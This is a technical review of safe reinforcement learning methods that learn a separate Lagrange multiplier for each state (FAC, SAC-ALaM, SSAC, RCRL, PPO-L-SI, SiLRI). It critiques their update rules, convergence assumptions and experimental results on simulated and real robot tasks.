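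The first regression step can't prevent them. If the target is positive, it differs from the current output by ρF, so gradient descent with learning rate β changes the weights by

2βρ F(s) ∇_w λ_w(s).

Ma and colleagues give FAC's gradient as F(s) ∇_w λ_w(s), with a single sampled action instead of the average over five. The first regression step points in the same direction as this gradient and differs only in length. If λ + ρF is negative, the target is zero and −λ/ρ replaces F in the formula. By Deng and colleagues' formulas, the combined factor, max(F, −λ/ρ), is also the derivative of the augmented Lagrangian with respect to the multiplier, so the first regression step is gradient ascent on the augmented Lagrangian.

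Regression can then differ from FAC's update in two ways, through clipping and through a target that stays fixed over several steps.

Clipping matters in safe states because once the multiplier reaches zero, its target is also zero and the state no longer affects the weights. Unclipped gradient ascent keeps pushing the output down, which can also lower the multiplier of a dangerous state nearby. A softplus output weakens this push near zero, so the benefit of clipping depends on the output layer, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify. The benefit is also limited in their experiments if the critic is accurate. Slack can't exceed the limit of 0.1 and ρ is at most 5, so clipping affects only states with multipliers below 0.5.

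A fixed target matters more in principle. This example uses the small network from before, λ(x) = wx + b. The near state's cost is 4 over the limit and the farther state's cost is 4 under it. With ρ = 0.05, the targets are 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for the near state and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for the farther one. The network can match both exactly, with w = 1.2 and b = −0.5. The table shows the regression at a learning rate of 0.1, first with the targets held fixed and then with the targets recomputed from the current network at every step. The policy and its costs don't change during the regression.

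| Regression steps | Near, fixed target | Farther, fixed target | Near, moving target | Farther, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.305 | 0.51 | 0.305 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 0.70 | 0.10 | none | none |

The first step raises both multipliers, as gradient ascent did. With fixed targets, the farther multiplier starts to fall at the fifth step, drops below its starting value after 13 steps and eventually reaches 0.1. With moving targets, every step repeats the first, so the farther multiplier rises as long as the regression continues.

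SAC-ALaM, as printed, uses moving targets. The current weights appear in both the prediction and the target of its loss. A stop-gradient operator keeps the gradient from passing through the target, but the target's value still changes after each step. The pseudocode stores copies of all four critics but not of the multiplier network. The theory instead computes the target from the previous iteration's multipliers. An implementation could follow the theory by computing the targets once before the five steps, but the paper doesn't say that its implementation does this.

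Even then, five steps may be too few. In the small example, fixed and moving targets still give similar results after five steps, and the farther multiplier is above its starting value in both cases.

Park and Van Hentenryck (2022), in *Self-Supervised Primal-Dual Learning for Constrained Optimization*, had already trained a multiplier network on the same target, though Zhang and colleagues don't cite them. Park and Van Hentenryck's method, PDL, learns to solve families of optimisation problems. One network maps a problem's parameters to a solution, and another maps them to multipliers. PDL does freeze a copy of the multiplier network before each round of regression, and it computes all targets from that copy.

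On convex problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints, PDL's objective values were on average 0.18% from the optimum, and its largest inequality violation averaged 0.001. For a network trained with a penalty and no multipliers, these averages were 0.68% and 0.030. This shows that regression on a fixed target can work well when the program can calculate the constraints exactly. Park and Van Hentenryck didn't test gradient ascent on the multiplier network, so we can't tell how much the regression contributed.

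### When does the penalty factor rise?

After each multiplier update, SAC-ALaM measures the overall violation over states from the buffer:

v = √E[max(F, −λ/ρ)²].

If v exceeds 1/ρ, the rule multiplies ρ by 1.01, capping it at 5, and it never lowers ρ. The quantity inside the square equals (λ_target − λ)/ρ, so the rule raises ρ, up to the cap, whenever the typical gap between the multipliers and their targets exceeds 1.

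The hyperparameter table gives no starting value for ρ. Starting from 1, ρ would reach its maximum of 5 after 162 increases, which would take at least 32,400 gradient steps. At the maximum, the threshold for v is 0.2, and v exceeds it if just one state in a hundred is more than 2 over the limit. In tasks where violations persist, ρ therefore probably stays at 5 for most of training. PDL raises ρ more selectively, only if the largest violation hasn't fallen enough since the previous round.

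Zhang and colleagues argue that capping ρ does no harm because a finite penalty factor is enough to recover the exact solution, but this holds only if the multiplier is correct. In state A with λ = 0, the cost is 10 + 10/(1 + ρ), which is above the limit for every finite ρ and equals 11.67 at ρ = 5. The slope of a quadratic penalty shrinks as the cost approaches the limit, so the penalty can't hold the cost there by itself. The fixed penalty κ from the *SafeRL-Kit* experiments can hold it there because its slope stays constant down to the limit.

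### What do the convergence theorems assume?

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the ideal version of their method, the multipliers converge weakly to an optimal multiplier function (Theorem 1) and any weak limit of the policies is an optimal policy for the constrained problem (Theorem 2).

The proofs assume that the return is concave and the cost convex in the policy, that each policy update finds the exact minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, and that the multiplier network matches its target exactly in every state. Under that last assumption, regression is equivalent to storing a separate multiplier for each state. The theorems therefore do not address interference between states that share weights, which is the problem the regression is supposed to solve.

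Weak convergence is also not enough for a statewise guarantee. The average over any fixed region of states converges, but the values in individual states may not. For example, a sequence of policies that alternate between x = 0 and x = 20 across ever narrower bands of states converges weakly to x = 10 everywhere. If the cost is x and the constraint is that it stay at or below 10, the weak limit is safe in every state, but each policy in the sequence violates the constraint in half of the states.

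The proof of Theorem 2 rules this out by assuming that costs converge in the ordinary sense whenever policies converge weakly. There is no particular reason to expect SAC-ALaM to produce such alternating policies, but the assumption excludes every task in which they are possible, including a version of the A/B task with a continuous range of initial states.

The argument also needs an optimal multiplier function to exist. Zhang and colleagues rely on convexity for this, but convexity isn't enough. Suppose the reward is x, the cost is x² and the limit is zero. Only x = 0 is allowed, but for any multiplier λ the agent picks x = 1/(2λ), so no finite multiplier keeps it at zero. Slater's condition would exclude this example, but it isn't among the stated assumptions. Infeasible states cause the same problem, since their multipliers have no finite optimum.

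Another gap is that the theory integrates over the whole state space, weighting each region in proportion to its size, while the algorithm averages over the replay buffer. The regression would have the same result either way if the network could match every target, but a real network can't, so the choice of states matters, as it does for FAC. That choice also affects v, and through v the penalty factor. SAC-ALaM also weights the cost in each visited state by that state's own multiplier, so it shares FAC's flaw at the junction.

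### Eight tasks with SAC as the base algorithm

The experiments use five robots (a point, a car, a swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant) in eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Depending on the task, the robot has to move fast without breaking a speed limit, reach a goal past obstacles, circle quickly within boundaries, or press buttons among hazards. Each method trained five times per task, for 4 million environment steps, with a cost limit of 0.1.

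| Name in the paper | Method |
|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | Single multiplier with dual ascent |
| SAC-LagNet | FAC |
| SAC-PID | Single multiplier with the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues |
| ASAC | APPO's single multiplier and quadratic term, moved to SAC |
| SAC-FPI | Feasible policy iteration, which uses a feasibility function and no multiplier |
| P3O | PPO with a fixed penalty on excess cost |
| CRPO | On-policy method that alternates between raising reward and lowering cost |

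Yang and colleagues report that feasible policy iteration achieved better constraint satisfaction and reward than existing methods on high-dimensional tasks.

Zhang and colleagues report returns and costs only as plots. For the main plot, they average each method's results over the last 10% of training, rescale them within each task so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then average over the eight tasks. SAC-ALaM has the best combination of return and cost, with narrower 95% confidence intervals than the baselines.

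This rescaling preserves the order of the methods but hides the size of the differences. Three methods with 1, 2 and 3 unsafe steps per episode would get the same scores as three methods with 1, 100 and 199. The plot therefore can't show whether SAC-ALaM's advantage is large enough to matter, or whether any method met the limit of 0.1.

The learning curves add some detail about individual methods, again without numbers. P3O and CRPO had trouble satisfying the constraint even in the easier goal tasks. The curves for ASAC and SAC-PID fluctuated less than those for SAC-Lag and FAC, but often ended at lower returns. In the harder tasks, such as those with buttons, SAC-Lag, P3O and CRPO violated the constraint severely, while FAC, SAC-PID and SAC-FPI were so conservative that their performance suffered.

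### FAC against a single multiplier on SAC

SAC-Lag and SAC-LagNet share a base algorithm, but SAC-Lag uses a single multiplier and SAC-LagNet uses a multiplier network, as FAC does. The original FAC experiments lacked this comparison. Both algorithms oscillated strongly. In the harder tasks, SAC-Lag was too unsafe and SAC-LagNet was too cautious. The shared base algorithm can't explain this difference, whereas it could have been the base algorithm that gave FAC lower cost and lower return in its original obstacle tasks.

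The cause could still be how quickly the multiplier changes rather than its dependence on the state. The hyperparameter table lists one learning rate for multipliers, 10⁻⁵, without indicating whether it also applies to SAC-Lag. A rate that suits a network with thousands of weights can make a single multiplier change very slowly, as in the TD3 comparison. However, SAC-Lag's strong oscillations suggest that its multiplier did change quickly.

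The limit of 0.1, about one unsafe step in a thousand, again removes most of the difference between the expectation and statewise constraints. It is also far stricter than the limits Spoor and colleagues recommend for these benchmarks. They suggest 15 and 40 unsafe steps per episode for the point robot's easier goal task, and 50 and 150 for its easier button task. With PPO and a single multiplier, the button task's return was 5.59 at a limit of 25 and 0.47 at a limit of 10. Such a strict limit may therefore require some of the caution that Zhang and colleagues criticise in FAC, though SAC-ALaM achieved higher returns on the same tasks.

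ASAC and SAC-ALaM both have a quadratic term, but ASAC uses one multiplier and SAC-ALaM uses many, so they offer another comparison between the two approaches. SAC-ALaM did better overall, which favours separate multipliers if the two methods were equally well tuned and estimated costs in the same way. SAC-ALaM takes the larger of two cost critics' predictions and averages it over five actions, but the paper doesn't say whether the baselines do the same.

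### Which change makes training steadier?

Zhang and colleagues plot SAC-ALaM and FAC side by side on two tasks, PointCircle2 and SwimmerVelocity. FAC swings widely and ends with a lower return, while SAC-ALaM stays stable and has fewer violations during training. Because the two algorithms differ in several ways, the comparison doesn't show which change is responsible.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the regression by testing a variant, SAC-ALaM-GA, that uses ordinary gradient ascent instead but keeps the quadratic penalty. Over five runs per task, the variant oscillated more and did worse on both return and cost. They conclude that gradient ascent fails to bring the multipliers to their targets and spreads errors to nearby states.

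The printed equations make that explanation doubtful. If SAC-ALaM computes new targets at every step, its five regression steps are gradient steps, and the two versions differ only in clipping and step length. Step length could matter a lot because the regression gradient contains a factor of 2ρ, which can be as large as 10, though an optimiser that rescales gradients would remove most of that difference. If the code holds the targets fixed instead, the five steps can do something that gradient ascent can't. The paper doesn't give the variant's learning rate or number of steps, so we can't tell from the ablation which of these possibilities is right.

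The experiments do not include an ablation of the quadratic penalty. This penalty made state A converge at every step size, so removing it while keeping the regression would show how much it contributes to the stability. Comparing SAC-ALaM-GA with FAC on the same tasks would also help, since both train the multiplier network by gradient ascent.

### Maps of the multiplier

Zhang and colleagues also drew heatmaps of λ(s) over the robot's position at several speeds. In the goal task, SAC-ALaM's multiplier is high in and around the obstacles and low elsewhere. As the robot's speed rises, the multiplier falls inside the obstacles, because a fast robot leaves them sooner. It rises around them, because a fast robot needs more room to brake. FAC's map lacks a clear separation between the area in and around the obstacles and the rest of the space.

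In the circle task, the robot travels anticlockwise inside a boundary. When the robot is stationary, SAC-ALaM's multiplier map is symmetric. When the robot moves east, the high values shift to the right, especially the lower right, where its momentum carries it towards the boundary. In the upper right, the robot is slowing down and the multiplier is lower. FAC's map doesn't show this pattern.

The maps are physically plausible even at extreme speeds that rarely occurred in training, which suggests that the network generalises well. However, Zhang and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They didn't compare the multipliers with measured future costs or count how often a high multiplier came before a violation.

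The values inside the obstacles also shouldn't be interpreted as complementary slackness suggests. If each step in an obstacle has a cost of 1, a robot already there has exceeded the limit of 0.1 whatever it does next. Every such state is infeasible, so its ideal multiplier is infinite at any speed. The finite values on the map, and their decline with speed, therefore depend on the learning rate and the length of training, and a threshold chosen for one run may not suit another.

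## What else can be constrained at each state?

FAC and SAC-ALaM both constrain a discounted sum of costs, but the multiplier network also works with other quantities. Let G(s, a) be any quantity that should be at most zero when the policy takes action a in state s. FAC's policy and multiplier updates still work when G replaces the predicted cost minus the limit. The choice of G affects how long before a violation G becomes positive, whether the multiplier can decrease after rising, and which states are feasible.

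### The change in a safety index

If the cost is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the critic learns about danger only from unsafe steps, and a policy that has become safe stops producing them. In their follow-up to FAC, the safe set actor-critic (SSAC), Ma and colleagues replaced this cost with a hand-designed danger score called a safety index. For collisions, the index is

φ(s) = σ + x_minⁿ − xⁿ − kẋ,

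where x is the distance to the obstacle, x_min is the smallest safe distance, and ẋ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative during an approach. The designer chooses σ, n and k. The index must not rise above zero, and if it is already positive it must fall by η per step until it reaches zero:

G(s, a) = φ(s′) − max(φ(s) − η, 0).

The critic's target is G, calculated from a single stored transition. This is equivalent to setting a cost critic's discount factor to zero, so errors in predictions about later states can't affect the target.

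For a car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s, with σ = 1, x_min = 4, n = 1 and k = 5, the index is zero at a distance of 105 m. If the car coasts for 0.1 seconds from there, the index rises to 2 and the multiplier increases, although a collision is still about five seconds away. If the car instead brakes fully at 5 m/s² for the same 0.1 seconds, the index falls to about −0.5.

The early warning makes the policy cautious, since this car could stop within 40 m. Lowering k to 2 would move the boundary to 45 m, but at 20 m/s even full braking couldn't stop the index from rising. The multiplier would then grow in a state from which the car can stop safely. Ma and colleagues avoid this by assuming an index for which some action always satisfies the constraint.

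In four Safety Gym tasks, SSAC's violations fell to zero, while CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag still had a few even with a limit of zero. SSAC earned less reward than some of these baselines, which cut through hazard zones. The baselines did not use the safety index, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the multiplier network.

### The worst future violation

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (RCRL) needs only a measure h(s) of how far a state is beyond the safe boundary, with negative values inside it. RCRL constrains the largest h(s) on the future path. For the quadrotor mentioned earlier, which must stay between heights of 0.5 and 1.5, the largest h(s) is −0.1 on a path that peaks at 1.4 and 0.1 on one that peaks at 1.6.

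The critic's target is

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), Q_h(s′, π(s′))).

RCRL's multiplier rises when Q_h is positive and falls when Q_h is negative, whereas FAC's multiplier can't fall when the cost limit is zero. RCRL also needs no cost limit, and its constraint doesn't let safe steps offset an unsafe one.

Discounting weakens this last property. Suppose the quadrotor flies at height 1, where h = −0.5, and then suddenly leaves the safe range by 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the critic's value t steps before the violation is 0.6 × 0.99ᵗ − 0.5. This value is negative when t ≥ 19, so the multiplier would fall in those states despite the coming violation.

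The quadrotor had to follow a circle that extends beyond the allowed heights. RCRL, built on SAC, learned to stay within those heights and track the circle closely where the limits allowed. SAC-Lag earned more reward but violated the constraint. Two other versions kept the multiplier network but changed the constrained quantity. The version that constrained a safety index flew above the upper limit. The version that used a control barrier function, another hand-designed score, stayed safe but only flew horizontally. The choice of constrained quantity therefore affected the results even when every state had its own multiplier.

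RCRL's experiments did not include FAC, but *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested PPO-based versions of both. It compared them with its own method, RESPO, which combines a single multiplier with an estimate of the probability of a future violation. On Point-Button, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations. FAC, with its limit set to zero, had low costs and low rewards on both Safety Gym tasks, and its average multiplier was up to nine times RESPO's. PPO-Lag with a limit of zero also earned very little reward, so the limit may explain FAC's low rewards better than its multiplier network does.

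The comparison may also put RCRL at a disadvantage. RESPO defines h as zero in every safe state. If the RCRL baseline used this definition, there were no negative values to lower its multiplier.

### A safety index for motorway driving

In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025) combined SSAC's safety index with FAC's multiplier network and trained the resulting algorithm, PPO-L-SI, with PPO. The preprint is from December 2025 but has a 2023 conference reference, so the work predates SAC-ALaM.

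The car drives on a simulated three-lane motorway and controls its steering and acceleration. It observes the nearest vehicle ahead and behind in each lane. The reward favours the right-hand lane and a speed of 25 m/s. The safety index has the same form as SSAC's, except that it omits the closing speed along the road when the other vehicle is in a different lane. Without this change, the index would treat overtaking a slow lorry like driving into it.

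The cost of a step is

c(s, a) = max[φ(s′) − max(φ(s) − η, 0), −0.1].

The lower bound of −0.1 limits the credit for moving further into safety, which would otherwise encourage excessive caution. Unlike SSAC, PPO-L-SI then adds up these costs over time. Its critic v_C(s) estimates their discounted sum minus the cost limit, and the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[−v(s) + λ(s) v_C(s)].

The multiplier rises in states where v_C is positive and falls where it is negative. PPO is on-policy, so these states come from driving with the latest policy.

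Summing the costs lets later safe steps offset an unsafe one, a problem that SSAC had avoided. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of safe steps at −0.1 contributes almost −10. A step that raises the index by 2 above its allowed value, like the coasting car's, would then have a total of about −7.9 if such a run followed it. With a limit of zero, the constraint would still hold, and the multiplier would fall. Fischer and colleagues don't give the discount factor for cost or the limit, so the size of this effect in their experiments is unknown.

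### From the learned policy to a planner

Fischer and colleagues wanted to improve model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short trajectory, carries out the first action, then plans again. To run in real time, their planner simplifies the problem around a reference trajectory, usually the previous plan. It therefore tends to refine that plan and can miss a better manoeuvre, such as passing on the other side of a vehicle. SRMPC simulates the PPO-L-SI policy a few steps ahead and gives the planner the resulting trajectory as its reference, though the planner can still depart from it.

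The tests of PPO-L-SI, the ordinary planner and SRMPC ran for 1,000 episodes of up to 400 steps each. Vehicles started about 25 m apart in light traffic and 15 m apart in dense traffic. An episode ended early if the car crashed or left the road.

| Traffic | Method | Crash or road exit (% of episodes) | Average steps | Return per step | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | PPO-L-SI | 30.8 | 348 | −13.4 | 23.11 |
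| | Ordinary MPC | 62.5 | 244 | −5.1 | 24.38 |
| | SRMPC | 21.5 | 357 | −3.1 | 24.63 |
| Dense | PPO-L-SI | 54.0 | 274 | −16.4 | 22.47 |
| | Ordinary MPC | 78.8 | 139 | −2.4 | 24.79 |
| | SRMPC | 35.3 | 305 | −4.0 | 24.47 |

SRMPC had the fewest failures in both conditions, about 30% fewer than PPO-L-SI in light traffic and 35% fewer in dense traffic. The learned policy and the planner seem to complement each other. PPO-L-SI avoided more crashes than the ordinary planner but followed the desired lane and speed less closely.

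None of these methods is close to safe. PPO-L-SI failed in nearly a third of episodes in light traffic and more than half in dense traffic, so the safety index did not produce the zero violations that Ma and colleagues reported for SSAC. Some of the random starts may have been infeasible, but the paper doesn't estimate how many.

The evidence for the multiplier network is weaker still. Fischer and colleagues compared PPO-L-SI's training performance only with that of unconstrained PPO. By the end of training, PPO-L-SI's failure rate was less than half of PPO's, and its return had been higher almost throughout. But PPO had neither the safety index nor any constraint, so a single multiplier with the same index might have achieved the same improvement.

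### When should a robot copy a person?

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (December 2025) uses the multiplier to weigh reward against imitating the person who sometimes takes over from the robot. Copying the person speeds up learning, but people are more reliable at some stages of a task than at others. For example, operators hanging a decorative knot on a hook pick up the knot in much the same way each time but vary far more in the stages that need precision.

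The algorithm, SiLRI, fits a Gaussian model to the person's actions. In each state, the model predicts an average action β(s) and a standard deviation σ_β(s). In the multiplier's loss, the constrained quantity is

G(s) = ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² − 6σ_β(s) − 0.1.

SiLRI calculates G directly from the outputs of the policy and the human model, so it needs no constraint critic. Its reward critic uses the usual target. Every state is feasible because the policy can always copy β(s), so the multiplier never has to grow without bound, whereas FAC's multiplier does in infeasible states.

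This constraint is looser than the one in the paper's problem statement, which limits the distance itself to 6σ_β(s). At σ_β = 0.05, the problem statement allows a distance of 0.3, while the training loss allows about 0.63. Even if the person always acts identically, the loss allows a distance of about 0.32.

The policy minimises

E[(−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²) / (λ(s) + 1)],

with the same division by λ + 1 that Bohez and colleagues used. To see how the multiplier settles, suppose the predicted return rises by 1 for each unit that a one-dimensional action moves away from the person's. The best deviation is then 1/(2λ).

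| Person's standard deviation | Allowed squared distance | Final multiplier | Final deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

If the reward for deviating is the same, the policy stays closer to a more consistent person than to a less consistent one. This depends on a good estimate of σ_β, which may be unreliable in states where nobody has intervened. The human model trains only after every 50 new intervention samples, because continuous training can shrink σ_β too far, which would tighten the constraint.

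Each update draws 128 transitions from the online buffer and 128 from a buffer of demonstrations and interventions. The multiplier network has a softplus output and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the policy's.

### Eight tasks on real robots

The researchers trained two kinds of robot arm on eight tasks, including opening a cabinet, folding a rag, inserting a USB plug and hanging a knot. Training began with 20 demonstrations per task and took 40 to 65 minutes. The robot received a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 at all other steps. An episode counted as successful only if the robot finished without help.

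The experiments compare SiLRI with three methods. HIL-SERL learns from reward using both the robot's and the person's data. ConRFT adds imitation with a fixed weight of 0.5 during online training. HG-DAgger learns only by imitation.

SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, about 18 minutes sooner. HG-DAgger did better in the first ten minutes but later became unstable. On the knot task, its success rate fell to 40% as more poor interventions entered the data, while SiLRI reached a stable 100% after an hour.

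The trained policies were then tested 15 times per task, with and without a disturbance such as moving the object just before the robot reached it. The table gives successes out of 15, converted from the reported success rates.

| Task | Condition | SiLRI | ConRFT | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close bin | Undisturbed | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| | Disturbed | 14 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Push a T-shaped block | Undisturbed | 10 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
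| | Disturbed | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hang knot | Undisturbed | 15 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| | Disturbed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick up spoon | Undisturbed | 13 | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| | Disturbed | 12 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

SiLRI was best or joint best in every row. Its lead is clearest on the undisturbed knot task and the disturbed bin task. Several other differences, such as 10 against 8 on the block task, could easily be due to chance in 15 trials.

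The human operator is another source of uncertainty, since the timing of interventions affects how well each method learns. The same operator trained all the methods on a given task and followed written rules about when to step in, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody can follow the rules strictly. On the block task, they also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one. SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% late in training. HG-DAgger averaged 63% after an hour, with a confidence interval extending down to 40%. These figures come from only two training runs per method.

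### Does the weight need to vary by state?

On the bin task, SiLRI performed much worse without the reward term. Without imitation, the robot performed almost as well but took about 13 minutes longer to learn. With a constant weight of 0.5 in place of λ(s), it learned as quickly as with the full method at first, but its success rate dropped later as more poor interventions arrived.

The constant weight is the closest comparison to a single learned multiplier in the experiments, but it can't change during training. In the cabinet task, SiLRI's average multiplier quickly rose above 1, then fell and settled around 0.3. A single learned multiplier could follow the same path, with strong imitation early and weak imitation later. The ablation therefore supports a weight that adapts over time, but it doesn't show that the weight must also differ between states. The comparison with ConRFT doesn't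 show this either, since ConRFT's weight is also fixed, and ConRFT uses a different kind of policy as well.

Training a policy using a single multiplier with the same limits for each state would be a useful test. If the policy kept imitating too strongly during the precise stage of the knot task, or too weakly during the pick-up, separate multipliers would have a clear advantage.

All the methods below update λ(s) by gradient ascent, rather than by SAC-ALaM's regression.

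| Method | Constrained quantity | Critic's target | λ(s) rises when | States that train λ(s) | Test against FAC or a single multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | Discounted future cost | Cost plus discounted next prediction | Predicted cost exceeds d | Replay buffer | Single: mixed results |
| SSAC | One-step change in a safety index | The measured change | The index rises too far or falls too slowly | Replay buffer | Single: fewer violations with SSAC |
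| RCRL | Worst future violation | Larger of current and next violation, discounted | Predicted worst violation is positive | Replay buffer or latest trajectories | Single: fewer violations with RCRL; FAC: only in RESPO's tests |
| PPO-L-SI | Discounted sum of safety-index costs | Sum of these costs, each at least −0.1, minus the limit | The predicted value is positive | Latest trajectories | None |
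| SiLRI | Distance from the person's action | No constraint critic | Squared distance exceeds 6σ_β + 0.1 | Online and intervention buffers | None; fixed weight of 0.5 only |
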